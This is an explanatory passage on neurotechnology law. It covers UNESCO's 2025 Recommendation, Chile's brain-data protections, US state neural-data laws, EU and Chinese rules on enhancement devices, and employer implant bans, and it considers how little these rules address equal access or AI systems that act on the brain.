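Most rules on neurotechnology deal with privacy and safety. The broadest is a Recommendation that UNESCO adopted in November 2025, which Smedley (2025) calls the first global framework on the ethics of neurotechnology. It covers products from design to disposal but isn't legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*.

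The Recommendation urges governments to protect mental privacy and prevent misuse by sellers and employers, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. It also warns about products that influence behaviour or make people dependent, a warning that could apply to an AI connected to the brain. It calls for fair distribution of therapeutic technology, which would help a paralysed person who can't afford an implant but wouldn't oblige anyone to share a device that made healthy people cleverer.

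Some countries and states have gone further and passed binding laws. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have added neural data to their privacy laws. These laws mainly govern who may collect and use recordings of the nervous system, so they barely regulate how an AI with write access to the brain may change someone's mind.

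A few rules do address enhancement. The European Union applies medical-device safety rules to equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull, even if the seller claims no medical purpose. China's 2024 ethics guidelines give priority to restoring lost abilities but allow some strictly regulated work on improving attention and memory. Both deal with whether enhancement is safe and acceptable for its users, but neither requires that everyone have access to it.

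Some American states also ban employers from requiring implants, as Pew Research Center notes. Such a ban would protect a worker whose boss ordered her to get an implant, but it would do much less for a lawyer without one who lost clients to a faster lawyer with one.
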